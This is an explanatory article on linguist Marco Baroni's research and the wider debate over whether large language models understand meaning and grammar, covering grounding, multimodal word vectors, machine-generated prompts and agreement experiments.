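# Marco Baroni on whether large language models understand language

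## Marco Baroni and the question of machine understanding

Marco Baroni is an Italian linguist who studies how neural networks handle language. He works at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona as a research professor of ICREA, a public foundation that recruits scientists for the Catalan government. Much of his work bears on whether large language models understand language, a dispute that spread well beyond linguistics once programs like ChatGPT began to produce fluent prose. A large language model is a very big neural network trained to assign probabilities to the next word or word piece in a text.

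### Career

Baroni began in phonology, writing papers on subjects such as vowel length in an Italian dialect. His curriculum vitae from about 2018, *Marco Baroni*, lists a first degree from Padua (1995), a doctorate in linguistics from the University of California, Los Angeles (2000), and short spells at a company in Redmond and an AI institute in Vienna. He then spent four years at the University of Bologna, where he began collecting web text on a large scale. He and his colleagues later released WaCky, a set of web corpora in English, French, German and Italian with more than a billion words.

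In 2006 he moved to the Center for Mind/Brain Sciences at the University of Trento, where he did the work on word meaning that he became known for. His 2010 paper with Alessandro Lenci, on a general framework for learning word meanings from corpora, won the Association for Computational Linguistics' ten-year test-of-time award. The runner-up was also his, according to his 2020 ICREA profile, *Marco Baroni*. He wrote that paper, *Nouns are Vectors, Adjectives are Matrices*, with Roberto Zamparelli.

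Baroni worked at Facebook's AI research laboratory in Paris from 2016 to 2021, according to Underline's speaker biography, *Marco Baroni*, overlapping with the ICREA post, which began in 2019. In *Nursing Turing's Child*, a talk at Cambridge, Baroni (2016) described an early project at the laboratory, an artificial environment in which machines would face simple tasks meant to bring out the basic abilities a system needs before it can interact with people and learn more from them. His interest has since moved from networks that communicate with one another to the inner workings of language models.

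### From word counts to language models

The Trento work belongs to distributional semantics, which represents a word's meaning as a vector (a list of numbers) computed from the contexts in which the word occurs. Suppose that in some body of text "dog" occurs near "bark" 40 times, near "leash" 25 times and near "engine" once. Its vector on those contexts is (40, 25, 1). If the vector for "puppy" is (12, 9, 0) and the vector for "car" is (1, 2, 50), then the vectors for "dog" and "puppy" point in almost the same direction, although "dog" is the more common word, and the vector for "car" points in a very different one. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for a right angle. The cosine is about 0.996 for "dog" and "puppy" and about 0.06 for "dog" and "car". Real systems use thousands of contexts and reweight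 the raw counts, but they are not given definitions of the words.

By the early 2010s there was another way to get such vectors. One could train a small network to predict a word's contexts and keep the numbers that it arrived at for each word. Baroni, Georgiana Dinu and Germán Kruszewski compared the two methods in 2014 and put their verdict in the title: *Don't count, predict!*

Language models take prediction much further. They treat the probability of a text as a product, in which each token (a word or word piece) has a probability given everything before it:

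P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

During training, the network receives a stretch of real text and outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary being the next one. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually comes next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The program adjusts each of the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. No one labels the nouns or the sentence structure. Companies that make chatbots train the model further to bring its answers closer to what users want, but most of what the model picks up about language comes from predicting the next token.

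Two network designs matter for Baroni's experiments, and Baroni (2021), in *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing*, a chapter that he revised in 2022, stresses how different they are. The LSTM (long short-term memory) takes in one token at a time and carries a memory forward. At each step the update has roughly this form:

new memory = f × old memory + i × new material

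Here f and i are values between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current token and its state so far. The closer f is to 1, the more of its old memory the network keeps. The Transformer has no such running memory and instead uses an operation called attention. For each token, it computes how relevant the other available tokens are, turns those scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to mix information from those tokens into the current token's vector. In a model that predicts the next word, only earlier tokens are available. The Transformer performs attention for all tokens in parallel and repeats it over many layers.

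The difference between LSTMs and Transformers shows when a verb has to agree with a subject twenty words earlier. An LSTM must retain whether the subject is singular or plural through twenty updates, while a Transformer can link the two positions directly. Engineers came to prefer Transformers, which underlie the well-known chatbots. But they may be worse models of people than LSTMs, since, as Baroni remarks, nobody reads a massive window of text all at once.

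In both designs a word's vector depends on the sentence around it, so "spring" gets different numbers in a text about mattresses and in one about April. Baroni calls distributional semantics a precursor of neural language models, and both derive their representations of words from the contexts in which those words appear.

### Three questions under one word

People who ask whether such a system understands language can mean different things. Some are asking whether its words connect to anything outside the text. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, illustrate the sceptics' case with a tickle. A person knows what the word means from having a body and feeling one, whereas a language model can use the word correctly but has only ever linked it to other words. The missing link is usually called grounding, and Baroni spent part of the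 2010s trying to supply some of it by adding information from images to word vectors.

Others have grammar in mind. An English speaker says "the smell of the onions is strong", using a singular verb even though the nearest noun, "onions", is plural. Linguists call the knowledge behind such judgments linguistic competence. A model may choose "is" every time, but that leaves open whether it does so through anything like a speaker's knowledge, and whether it could have acquired that knowledge from the amount of language a child hears.

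Someone who learns the verb "to fax" can immediately understand "fax it twice", "don't fax it" and "whoever faxed this". On the standard account, this ability comes from compositionality. In *Is compositionality overrated?*, a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Baroni (2020) defined compositionality as the property by which expressions for new, composite meanings are formed by combining the expressions for their parts according to rules. Linguists agree, he added, that it is central to natural language because it lets people express infinitely many ideas with finite means. Neural networks often failed at this kind of generalization, even when the new examples followed a predictable pattern.

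These questions can have different answers for the same system. Many critics say roughly that a chatbot's grammar is excellent but its words mean nothing to it. A robot with a camera might connect the word "cup" to cups and still misinterpret "the cup behind the other cup". Much of the public argument confuses the questions, so that people use evidence about verb agreement to answer a point about whether a system knows what "tickle" means.

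Even so, sorting out the questions does not remove the disagreement. Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey that asked 480 active researchers in natural-language processing whether they agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some nontrivial sense. Of the respondents, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. These specialists had read the same papers and, in many cases, built the same systems. Experiments could do little to settle the question, because it concerned what some future model could do with unlimited resources. The respondents presumably disagreed about what would count as understanding.

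Mitchell and Krakauer give an example. BERT, an early Transformer, came close to human performance on a test in which the system reads an argument and picks the statement that fits it. Then a research group noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right answer. When the group altered the data so that these cues no longer worked, BERT fell to nearly random guessing. Sceptics and more hopeful readers can accept both results and still interpret them differently. Sceptics take them as a warning about every impressive score, while more hopeful readers conclude that one benchmark was badly made and one model was weak.

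Mitchell and Krakauer take the sceptical reading quite far. They suggest that models of the size then current could absorb so many correlations that any test designed for people might contain patterns that permit a near-perfect score without humanlike understanding. If so, no amount of success on such tests could show that a model understands. This is a fair point about method, but a sceptic who accepts it can no longer cite test failures as evidence against understanding without saying what a success would have shown. The systems they had in view, such as GPT-3 and PaLM, are now old, and later ones score far higher, but this will not persuade anyone who thinks scores are the wrong kind of evidence.

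They also identify three questions on which the two camps disagree. The first is whether it is a category mistake to speak of understanding at all in a system that only associates tokens with tokens. The second is whether such a system, even without physical experience, could build something like the concepts and mental models that people rely on. The third is whether, if it doesn't, its statistics could still produce abilities equivalent to human understanding, in which case it is unclear why anyone should keep calling those statistics shortcuts. An argument about definitions might settle the first question. The second depends on what is inside the network and is the closest to Baroni's present research.

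### What Baroni has said

In his 2022 chapter, talk abstracts and published research aims, Baroni gives no direct yes or no on whether language models understand language. He addresses narrower questions. In the chapter, he proposes that linguists treat trained networks as theories of grammar. His 2023 *Nature* paper with Brenden Lake examines whether a network can combine familiar words in new ways as people do. Neither work addresses the question of contact with the world.

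Baroni is also careful with weighty terms. In the conclusion of the chapter, he puts "grammatical competence" in quotation marks when he writes about networks. In the full title of his keynote at COLING, a computational linguistics conference, he asks whether what machines exchange is "language", again in quotation marks (Underline, *Machine-to-machine communication*, 2022). The quotation marks are weak evidence on their own, but they are consistent with his other statements.

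In 2024 Alessandro Panunzi of the University of Florence interviewed Baroni for GSCP, the speech-research group of the Italian Linguistics Society, with Franco Cutugno of the University of Naples moderating. According to the abstract in GSCP's *IA e IU, intelligenza artificiale (linguistica) e intelligenza umana (linguistica)*, they discussed ALiEN, Baroni's project on the language that emerges when two deep networks have to invent a protocol to communicate. They also discussed what AI can contribute to the study of cognition in communication, the future of AI, and the linguistic terms "syntagmatic" and "paradigmatic". Words stand in a syntagmatic relation when they occur together, like "drink" and "coffee", and in a paradigmatic one when they can replace each other, like "coffee" and "tea". The terms suit language models, which learn from syntagmatic relations and end up with vectors that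 reflect paradigmatic ones. The abstract lists the topics but not Baroni's answers, so it does not reveal his view on machine understanding.

The latest version of Baroni's ICREA profile, *Marco Baroni*, lists a signed definition of "intelligenza" ("intelligence") that he wrote for the Zingarelli, a standard Italian dictionary. The same caution applies here, because the profile does not quote the definition or indicate whether it extends to machines.

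His recent talks are more informative about where he thinks the puzzles lie. In 2024 he lectured in the Basque Country, Trento and Trieste on what he calls unnatural language, according to his ICREA profile for that year, *Marco Baroni*. The term covers machine-generated prompts, which are strings found by automatic search that steer a language model to a particular output but look mostly like gibberish to a human reader. If a model responds to such a string much as it does to an ordinary sentence, then it processes sentences differently from us in some respect. But the title of *Evil twins are not that evil*, a 2025 paper he wrote with Nathanaël Rakotonirina and others, suggests that such prompts may be less alien than they look.

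Baroni's stated aims shifted between 2020 and 2024. In 2020 his ultimate goal was "a more precise characterization of what is unique about the human language faculty", in the words of the ICREA profile, and networks were a means to it. By 2024 he wanted to understand the internal workings of the networks themselves, partly by feeding models inputs unlike anything in their training data and partly by measuring the complexity of their internal representations with tools from probability, linear algebra and information theory. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Ginn Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) is an example of this work. It examines whether language models suffer from a known problem in high-dimensional spaces, where a few points are near neighbours of a great many others, and traces such points in the models' predictions to frequent tokens that suit the context.

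DeCoR, the largest project in this line of work, is only beginning. In November 2026 the European Research Council awarded it €9,946,756. Baroni coordinates the project with the physicist Matthieu Wyart in Lausanne and Alessandro Laio, a specialist in high-dimensional data, in Trieste. According to *Matthieu Wyart awarded ERC Synergy Grant* (Machado, 2026), the project starts from the observation that a sentence, its paraphrase, its translation and a picture of the scene produce converging activity deep inside a network. Different models, trained on different data, appear to arrive at a shared code. The teams plan to extract that code from many systems and break it down into concepts and the relations between them, the "who did what to whom" of a sentence. They also want to use the mathematics of statistical physics to explain why learning produces the code, working with small artificial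 languages simple enough to analyse.

The project description refers without qualification to how models "encode and learn the meaning of their inputs". This is stronger language than Baroni uses in the chapter, but it comes from a text about a joint project and is not a quotation from him. Scare quotes appear again in Ioan's (2026) Catalan announcement, *Els investigadors ICREA Iñaki Martín-Subero i Marco Baroni reben dues ERC Synergy*, where AI systems "understand" the meaning of words and images, though the punctuation is ICREA's. Such convergence would be good evidence that a network's internal states track sameness of meaning across very different inputs, which is more than we would expect from word-by-word association. A critic with the tickle in mind could accept this and reply that a sentence and its translation have similar patterns of use, which a network could pick up without any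 contact with what the sentences are about.

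## Whether meaning can be learned from text alone

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes a well-known argument for the sceptics' side, that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. The paper defines form as anything observable about language, such as sounds, marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning links form to something outside language, and the paper treats it as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is the communicative intent, or what a speaker wants to convey with e. Understanding e means working out i, but a language model is trained on expressions without the intents behind them.

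They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is extremely good at statistics, and it learns to predict how B will answer almost anything A types. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about ropes and nails. But then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail here, because it has never had any way to connect the word "stick" with sticks. Its earlier answers had seemed meaningful only because A interpreted them.

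They argue that more text would not help, because people keep having new things to say about a changing world. Similarly, they say nobody could fairly expect a model to execute a Java program if it had seen all the Java on GitHub but never what any program does when it runs. They acknowledge that some of that code consists of unit tests, which state the output a program should give for a certain input, and that a learner equipped to recognise these would have partial grounding.

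The argument contains two claims. The first, that a text-only learner lacks meaning, follows almost directly from the definition, so no experiment could refute it. The second is a prediction that such a learner will show this lack when it faces something new. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks, so the prediction has held up poorly, at least for conversation by text. This isn't a clean refutation, though, because companies also train chatbots on human ratings and often on images, and the web is full of material that works a little like unit tests, such as recipes followed by comments on how the dish came out.

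The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the underlying difficulty the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese cannot learn the language from a Chinese dictionary, since every definition leads only to more Chinese words. In his 2025 article *Language writ large*, Harnad maintains that ChatGPT does not understand because it has no direct sensorimotor grounding, meaning no connection between words and things through seeing, touching and handling them. People can learn many words from descriptions alone (if you have seen horses and stripes, someone can explain "zebra" to you), but only because they have grounded other words directly.

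Harnad also requires understanding to be felt, which Bender and Koller do not. He says it feels like something to understand that the cat is on the mat. He thinks GPT-4 has no such feeling, although it has the practical side of understanding "to an astounding extent". He admits he is surprised by how much it can do, and conjectures that language on a very large scale contains regularities that make up for some of what the model lacks.

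### The case for text

The opposing case can start from the same dictionary. Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, draws on the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who held that most words can be defined by other words, while a few must be taken as given, like the axioms of mathematics. Nobody learns "justice" by having it pointed out. To use the word, a speaker needs to know how it connects to "fairness", "law", "crime" and so on, and text contains many of these connections. People also have no trouble using expressions without a referent, such as "perpetual motion machine".

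Harnad and Borchmann therefore largely agree on how a vocabulary is organised. A small base rests on something other than words, and words explain the rest. They disagree about systems that lack this base. Harnad thinks nothing in the structure means anything to such a system. Borchmann thinks a language model should be judged by whether it has mastered the relations between words, and he calls it irrelevant whether this amounts to humanlike understanding. That may be a reasonable way to judge software, but it leaves open whether the model understands language.

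A better argument for text is that people mostly write about the world, so the patterns in their writing should reflect how the world is arranged. A learner with only text might then be like someone with an accurate map that has no place names, who could measure the distance between two cities but not say which dot was Barcelona. Researchers can test how accurate the map is and how much more the learner needs to attach the names, so the dispute is partly empirical.

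### Adding images to word vectors

Baroni does not seem to have answered Bender and Koller in print, so one has to infer his position from his research. He made much of their complaint six years before they did, and they cite a 2014 paper of his when noting that some researchers already knew that similarities between words do not connect words to the world. *Multimodal and Cross-Modal Distributional Semantics*, his description of a talk from the same year, lists two problems with vectors computed from text. The first is the lack of grounding, by which he means here that the vectors contain no perceptual information, although human concepts plainly do. The second is the lack of reference, which he calls "perhaps an even more serious problem", because a theory that cannot link expressions to states of the world cannot explain how we talk about things.

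Colours illustrate the first problem. *Grounding word representations in the visual world* (Baroni, 2015), the slides for a talk in Grenoble, lists what text-only vectors implied about familiar objects: clover is blue, coffee is green and crows are white. The errors probably arose because writers seldom mention what everyone can see. To correct them, his group built a model that learned each word's vector by predicting the words around it and, where a picture was available, the picture's visual features. The correlation with people's judgments of word similarity rose from 0.70 to 0.75 on a general test and from 0.48 to 0.63 on a test of visual similarity. The nearest neighbours of "donut" changed from "fridge", "diner" and "candy", which turn up in the same texts as donuts, to "pizza", "sushi" and "sandwich", which are things of the same kind.

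The gain was smaller for abstract words. Baroni reported a test in which people compared the picture the model placed closest to a word with a decoy. The model had seen no pictures for any of these words in training. People significantly preferred the model's picture for 53% of concrete words but only 23% of abstract ones. This somewhat supports Borchmann's point about "justice", since pictures seem to contribute less where a word's meaning depends mostly on other words.

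To account for reference, the group needed a link between a particular object and a word. Lazaridou, Bruni and Baroni (2014), in *Is this a wampimuk?*, consider an agent that has to decide whether there is a dog in the room. The agent can learn from text vectors that dogs are related to cats, but not what a dog looks like. They therefore learned a mapping from image vectors to text vectors. As an invented example with only two numbers per vector, suppose that an image vector records the amount of fur and the number of straight edges, and that a text vector records how often a word occurs near "feed" and near "drive".

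| | Image vector (fur, edges) | Text vector ("feed", "drive") |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 0) | (6, 2) |
| truck | (0, 2) | (2, 6) |
| hamster | no picture in training | (9, 5) |
| bus | no picture in training | (3, 9) |

The system trains on the two complete pairs, cat and truck. They fix the mapping:

"feed" value = 3 × fur + 1 × edges

"drive" value = 1 × fur + 3 × edges

Now someone shows the system a photograph of a hamster, with the image vector (3, 1). The mapping turns this into (10, 6), which has a cosine of 0.999 with the text vector for "hamster", compared with 0.976 for "cat" and 0.76 for "bus". The system answers "hamster", although it has never been given a picture with that label.

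This works only if the two spaces have similar layouts. If what people wrote about hamsters were unrelated to their being small furry animals, the mapping would send the photograph to the wrong place. So a correct answer is evidence that text vectors contain structure that matches how things look. However, the link to the world came from the labelled pairs, not from the text.

Lazaridou and colleagues used vectors of 300 numbers, text of 2.7 billion words and a small neural network as the mapping. In one test they trained the network on 71 kinds of object and held back one kind from each category, so its training included otters and seals but not dolphins. In a harder test, closer to a child's situation, the new word's text vector came from very few sentences, such as "We found a cute, hairy wampimuk sleeping behind the tree." The network could make sensible guesses even from a single sentence.

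The guesses were still rough. Baroni later reported a test in the other direction, from a word to one of about 5,100 pictures. A mapping learned this way from the text vectors of 2015 placed the right picture among its top fifty 31% of the time, compared with 1% by chance, but ranked it first only 2.3% of the time.

*Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (Gupta, Boleda, Baroni and Padó, 2015) reported that word vectors learned from text contain specific information about the world. They encode referential attributes, which are properties of the thing a word names, such as Italy's population. This information would be a correlate of meaning by Bender and Koller's standard, because having a country's statistics is different from being able to tell which country someone is talking about.

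### When English works differently for machines

*Communication breakdown* (Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2022), which Baroni co-wrote, gives a reason to doubt that systems trained on both images and text use words much as we do, as they should if images supply what text lacks. The task was to use a caption to pick out a target frame from a set of ten nearly identical frames from the same video scene. People wrote one set of captions while looking at all ten frames, so they mentioned small details that set the target apart. A captioning program wrote the other set after seeing only the target. Its captions were short and often wrong, such as "A picture of a kitchen with a bunch of televisions on it."

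A neural image retriever nevertheless did better with the machine captions, finding the target 27.9% of the time, compared with 17.4% with the human captions and 10% by chance. Dessì and colleagues then gave the task to 36 people, using 1,044 items chosen so that the retriever would score exactly 50% with machine captions.

| Who picks the frame | With human captions | With machine captions |
|---|---|---|
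| People | 54.3% | 12.8% |
| Neural retriever | 16.3% | 50.0% |

The machine captions were in plain English, yet people could get almost no information from them, while the retriever could get a fair amount about which frame was meant. Baroni and his co-authors call this a possible cautionary tale about whether neural models "understand language" (their quotation marks). They point out that they tested one captioner with one retriever, and that both used the same kind of image encoder, CLIP. Two programs that share a component might well share a code that people cannot read. Even so, the result counts against the idea that exposure to images is enough to give a system's words the meanings they have for English speakers. It does not bear on what can be learned from text alone, because both programs had learned from images.

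Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, compared how two language models respond to ordinary questions of fact and to machine-generated strings that look like gibberish but bring out the same facts. The larger model answered correctly 46.1% of the time when given gibberish and 28.8% when given human wording. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in active internal units was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same type and 13 to 26 between prompts of different types. Units typical of human prompts responded to ordinary words, while many of those typical of machine prompts responded to fragments of computer code and odd symbols.

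So a model can reach the same answer by different internal routes. This matters when inferring understanding from correct answers, although it leaves open whether the route for ordinary English involves meaning. Kervadec and colleagues thought only natural prompts might engage a truly linguistic circuit. They could not say why the other route existed, and their models were small even for 2023. The two routes also overlapped more in the larger model.

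Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, found that some such prompts carry over from one model to another, and that the more general ones contain more English words. Baroni (2024), in the summary of his talk *Unnatural Language Processing*, took this kind of transfer as a hint of "a shared 'universal' but unnatural LM code". He added that a full understanding of how and why models respond to such strings "remains elusive".

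A later study made the strings seem less strange and ordinary prompts stranger. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) examined six models and found that the last token of an unintelligible prompt usually leads quite naturally into the model's continuation. Some of the other tokens are loosely related keywords, and some have no effect on the output (about a fifth in the main model tested, and fewer in most of the others). Replacing a keyword sometimes changed the output to match, much as it would in a normal sentence.

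Rakotonirina and colleagues then took ordinary English passages and deleted tokens for as long as the model's continuation stayed the same. On average, they could remove 61% of the passage. They suggest that models may rely on "a simplified model of language" in which not every word has a grammatical or semantic function. Shuffling the remaining tokens ruined the continuation, so the models were doing more than picking up keywords. The test is fairly coarse, because it records only the most likely continuation, and a deleted word could have changed the probabilities of others. People can also often finish a sentence while ignoring half of it. The result is evidence about how models process text, but not about whether they have access to meaning.

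### Abstraction in the middle layers

Baroni's work with Alessandro Laio, one of his DeCoR partners, examines the layers between a model's input and output. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) measured the intrinsic dimension of the activity in each layer of five models. Intrinsic dimension is roughly how many independent numbers are needed to locate a point in a dataset. A tangled garden hose takes up three-dimensional space, but one number, the distance along the hose, locates any point on it. The models represented each text by 4,096 numbers per layer, while the intrinsic dimension was on the order of ten.

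In most of the models, the dimension rose sharply from about the sixth or seventh layer and fell again by the twentieth. Untrained models showed no peak, and when the researchers shuffled the words of the input, the dimension stayed low in every layer. To find out what information the layers contained, Cheng and colleagues trained small classifiers to answer questions about a sentence from a single layer's activity. Around the peak, the classifiers got worse at telling how long the sentence was or which words were in it, but were at or near their best at telling whether it was well formed and whether it made sense. Activity at the peak in one model also predicted activity at the peak in another.

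This is good evidence that the models move from the wording of a text to something more abstract. But a system could learn which sentences make sense from which words tend to occur together, so the finding is a correlate of meaning that Bender and Koller could accept without changing their conclusion. Cheng and colleagues also leave it to future work to show that the rise in dimension causes the better linguistic processing.

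A comparison between text and images puts more pressure on the octopus argument. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, with Baroni and Laio among them, used a measure called information imbalance. Take N items that each have a representation in two systems, X and Y. For every item, find its nearest neighbour in X, and look up how near that neighbour is in Y, where rank 1 is the nearest. Then

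Δ(X → Y) = 2 × average rank / (N − 1)

A score near 0 means that neighbours in X are also neighbours in Y, and a score near 1 means that knowing the neighbours in X does not help predict those in Y. With 1,000 items, a score of 0.10 corresponds to an average rank of about 50, compared with about 500 by chance.

Acevedo and colleagues gave photographs to DINOv2, a vision network, and human-written captions of the same photographs to DeepSeek-V3, a large language model. The two models had not been trained together. The score from text to images was about 0.10 at best, and from images to text about 0.30. CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, reached only about 0.25 between its own image and text encoders. Within DeepSeek-V3, the central layers were again those in which a sentence best predicted its translation.

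Bender and Koller describe a similar set-up in a thought experiment about a model that has English text and a large pile of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. They say the model could not answer questions about a photograph because the information is missing from its training data. The new result suggests that less is missing than they supposed. If captions and photographs fall into similar arrangements, the arrangements alone contain clues about which text goes with which picture. However, Acevedo and colleagues measured the similarity using the correct pairs, which the networks did not have. They say the ultimate question is what kind of semantic features the systems share. The similarity is so far the strongest correlate of meaning in Baroni's work, but it does not amount to reference.

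Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) help to explain why in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*. The team, which includes Acevedo and Baroni's other DeCoR partner, Matthieu Wyart, built pairs of artificial languages with the same abstract rules but different surface rules and symbols. Transformers trained on them developed similar representations of "translated" sentences, especially in the middle layers, as real models do. The team cautions that the evidence for convergence in real models depends on the measure, and is much weaker when whole spaces are compared than when neighbourhoods are. The artificial sentences are not about anything. Similar representations can therefore arise from shared structure alone, and finding them in a language model cannot by itself show that its words refer to anything.

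Doshi and colleagues also distinguish similarity, in which two languages have the same neighbourhoods, from alignment, in which they use the same coordinates, so a method for reading information from one works on the other. Alignment appeared only when the training data contained enough sentences that mixed the two languages. Those sentences connected the artificial languages' maps, which already had much the same shape, just as the labelled pictures of cats and trucks connect the maps in the example above.

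## Whether language models are theories of human grammar

Apart from meaning, there is the question of linguistic competence, which matters to linguists because of an old dispute about how children acquire it.

A child learning English hears sentences like "The boy is happy" and "Is the boy happy?" These fit both a rule that moves the first "is" to the front and a rule that moves the "is" of the main clause. The two rules give different results for "The boy who is crying is happy". Moving the first "is" produces "Is the boy who crying is happy?", which no English speaker would accept. Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little to exclude the wrong rule, so they must already favour rules that refer to sentence structure. This argument from the poverty of the stimulus is the best-known argument for nativism, the view that humans are born with knowledge or biases specific to language.

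Any learner faces the same problem. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, illustrate it by asking what f(4) is if f(3) is 6. The answer is 7 if the function adds 3, 8 if it doubles its input, and 6 if it always returns 6. All three functions fit the example, so a learner's answer depends on its inductive bias, its built-in preference for some generalizations over others that fit the same data.

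### Three views of networks that learn grammar

Researchers who test networks on grammar have often presented their results as evidence against nativism. Tal Linzen, whose 2016 study of verb agreement started much of this work, told Baroni that if a simulation shows there is plenty of data for learning some phenomenon, "maybe there's nothing to explain!" Shammur Chowdhury and Roberto Zamparelli wrote in 2018 that a network with human-like intuitions would count against innate grammar. This reasoning assumes the network starts as a blank slate, so whatever it learns must have been in the data.

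Steven Piantadosi took a stronger position in 2023. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) counts him among those who would set aside traditional theories of linguistic structure because they did nothing to help engineers build machines that use language. On this view, linguists should start again from neural networks.

Many generative linguists, who follow Chomsky in describing grammar with explicit rules over symbols, think neural networks reveal little about human linguistic competence. According to Futrell and Mahowald, Danny Fox and Roni Katzir argue that language models are too unlike people, and are trained on too much text, to be relevant. Katzir and others also deny that the models have learned the key properties of human language. Another objection is that neural networks can approximate any pattern, so their ability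 to approximate English is uninformative. Ptolemy's astronomy had the same weakness, since it could reproduce any planet's path by adding enough circles to circles.

Baroni thinks trained networks should matter to linguists, but he rejects the blank-slate argument that his colleagues give for studying them.

### Four strings and two rules

His argument starts from how networks are built. The blank-slate description may have suited the simple networks of the 1980s, he says, but an LSTM and a Transformer each have an elaborate structure before training. This would matter little if every network drew the same conclusions from the same data. Baroni uses Kharitonov and Chaabouni's experiment to show that they do not. In his version, the entire training set is four strings:

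| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| aabaa | b |
| bbabb | a |
| aaaaa | a |
| bbbbb | b |

"Copy the middle letter" and "copy the third letter" both fit all four. If the trained network is then given *aaabaaa*, the middle-letter rule gives *b*, the fourth letter, and the third-letter rule gives *a*. Nothing in the training data favours either answer. The middle-letter rule stands in for rules about structure, because it depends on the shape of the whole string, and the third-letter rule stands in for rules about word order.

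Baroni reports that two architectures, Transformers and LSTMs with attention, strongly preferred the middle letter, while the other two, LSTMs without attention and convolutional networks, which read a sequence through a sliding window, strongly preferred the third. Kharitonov and Chaabouni's published figures show a less clear split. They used nine-letter training strings, so their positional rule was "copy the fifth letter", and they trained each architecture 100 times from different random starting points.

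| Architecture | Runs that always copied the middle letter | Runs that always copied the fifth letter |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 69% | 0% |
| LSTM with attention | 30% | 0% |
| LSTM without attention | 5% | 0% |
| Convolutional network | 0% | 100% |

The other runs followed neither rule perfectly. On a more sensitive measure, which tracks how easily a network learns further examples of each rule, even the LSTM without attention leaned towards the middle letter, so the split is three to one.

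Baroni's argument still holds after this correction, because it only requires that some architectures diverge when trained on the same data. The differences in their preferences must then come from the learners. A network's success at English grammar depends on both the text and the network's biases, so it doesn't prove that an unbiased learner would succeed.

The experiment doesn't establish nativism either. Nativism requires biases specific to language, and nobody designed the Transformer to favour structural rules. Kharitonov and Chaabouni point out that the preference arose without explicit wiring, which fits an older proposal by Jeffrey Elman and others that human biases could come from low-level constraints in the brain. One can still make a weaker argument against nativism, that if a learner can acquire grammar with biases nobody tailored to it, then tailored biases are unnecessary,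 at least for a learner with that much text.

Futrell and Mahowald describe an experiment that resembles the letter puzzle but is closer to English. Ahuja and others (2025) trained language models on English-like text in which subjects and verbs were always adjacent. The text included sentences like "I saw the key to the cabinets" but never ones like "The key to the cabinets is on the table." The models still preferred "is" to "are" in the second sentence, although a rule based on the nearest noun would have fitted their training data equally well.

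### A trained network as a grammar

Baroni proposes that an untrained architecture is a general theory that defines a space of possible grammars, rather than a blank slate. Training it on Italian text turns it into a grammar of Italian, a system that predicts whether an idealized speaker would find a sentence acceptable. Generative linguists similarly distinguish between a universal grammar that all humans share and the grammar of a particular language that a child acquires.

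One difficulty is that a network's biases do not depend only on its architecture. Kharitonov and Chaabouni's LSTMs lost their preference for the middle letter when trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables units during training. Ahuja's group found that changing the training objective could lead a network to learn a structural rule instead of a word-order rule from the same data. The "general theory" therefore has to include the training procedure as well as the architecture.

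It is also unclear how to get acceptability judgments from a language model, which outputs only probabilities. In Futrell and Mahowald's example, GPT-2 assigned a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ to "Snails died the old" and about 2⁻⁵⁵ to "The ancient crustaceans expired." The ungrammatical string was about 64 times more probable because its words are more common. Researchers avoid this problem by comparing sentences that differ at one point, such as "the keys to the cabinet are" and "the keys to the cabinet is". Baroni acknowledges that linguists still disagree about the best method and about whether the judgments should be graded. His proposal therefore needs a further assumption about how probability relates to acceptability. Linguists face a similar problem with people, whose judgments also depend on word frequency, length and memory.

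### Agreement over a distance

Gulordava, Bojanowski, Baroni and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in four languages in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018). They trained LSTMs to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. They then took real sentences in which at least three words separated two words that must agree in number, and checked whether the networks gave the correct form of the second word a higher probability than the wrong one.

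A network might pass the test without using grammar, by associating "bark" with "dogs" rather than "neighbourhoods". To rule this out, the researchers also replaced the content words with random ones of the same grammatical form. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

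| | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, real sentences | 92.1 | 81.0 | 94.7 | 96.1 |
| LSTM, nonsense sentences | 85.5 | 74.1 | 80.8 | 88.8 |
| Counts of five-word sequences, nonsense sentences | 52.8 | 43.4 | 61.7 | 56.8 |

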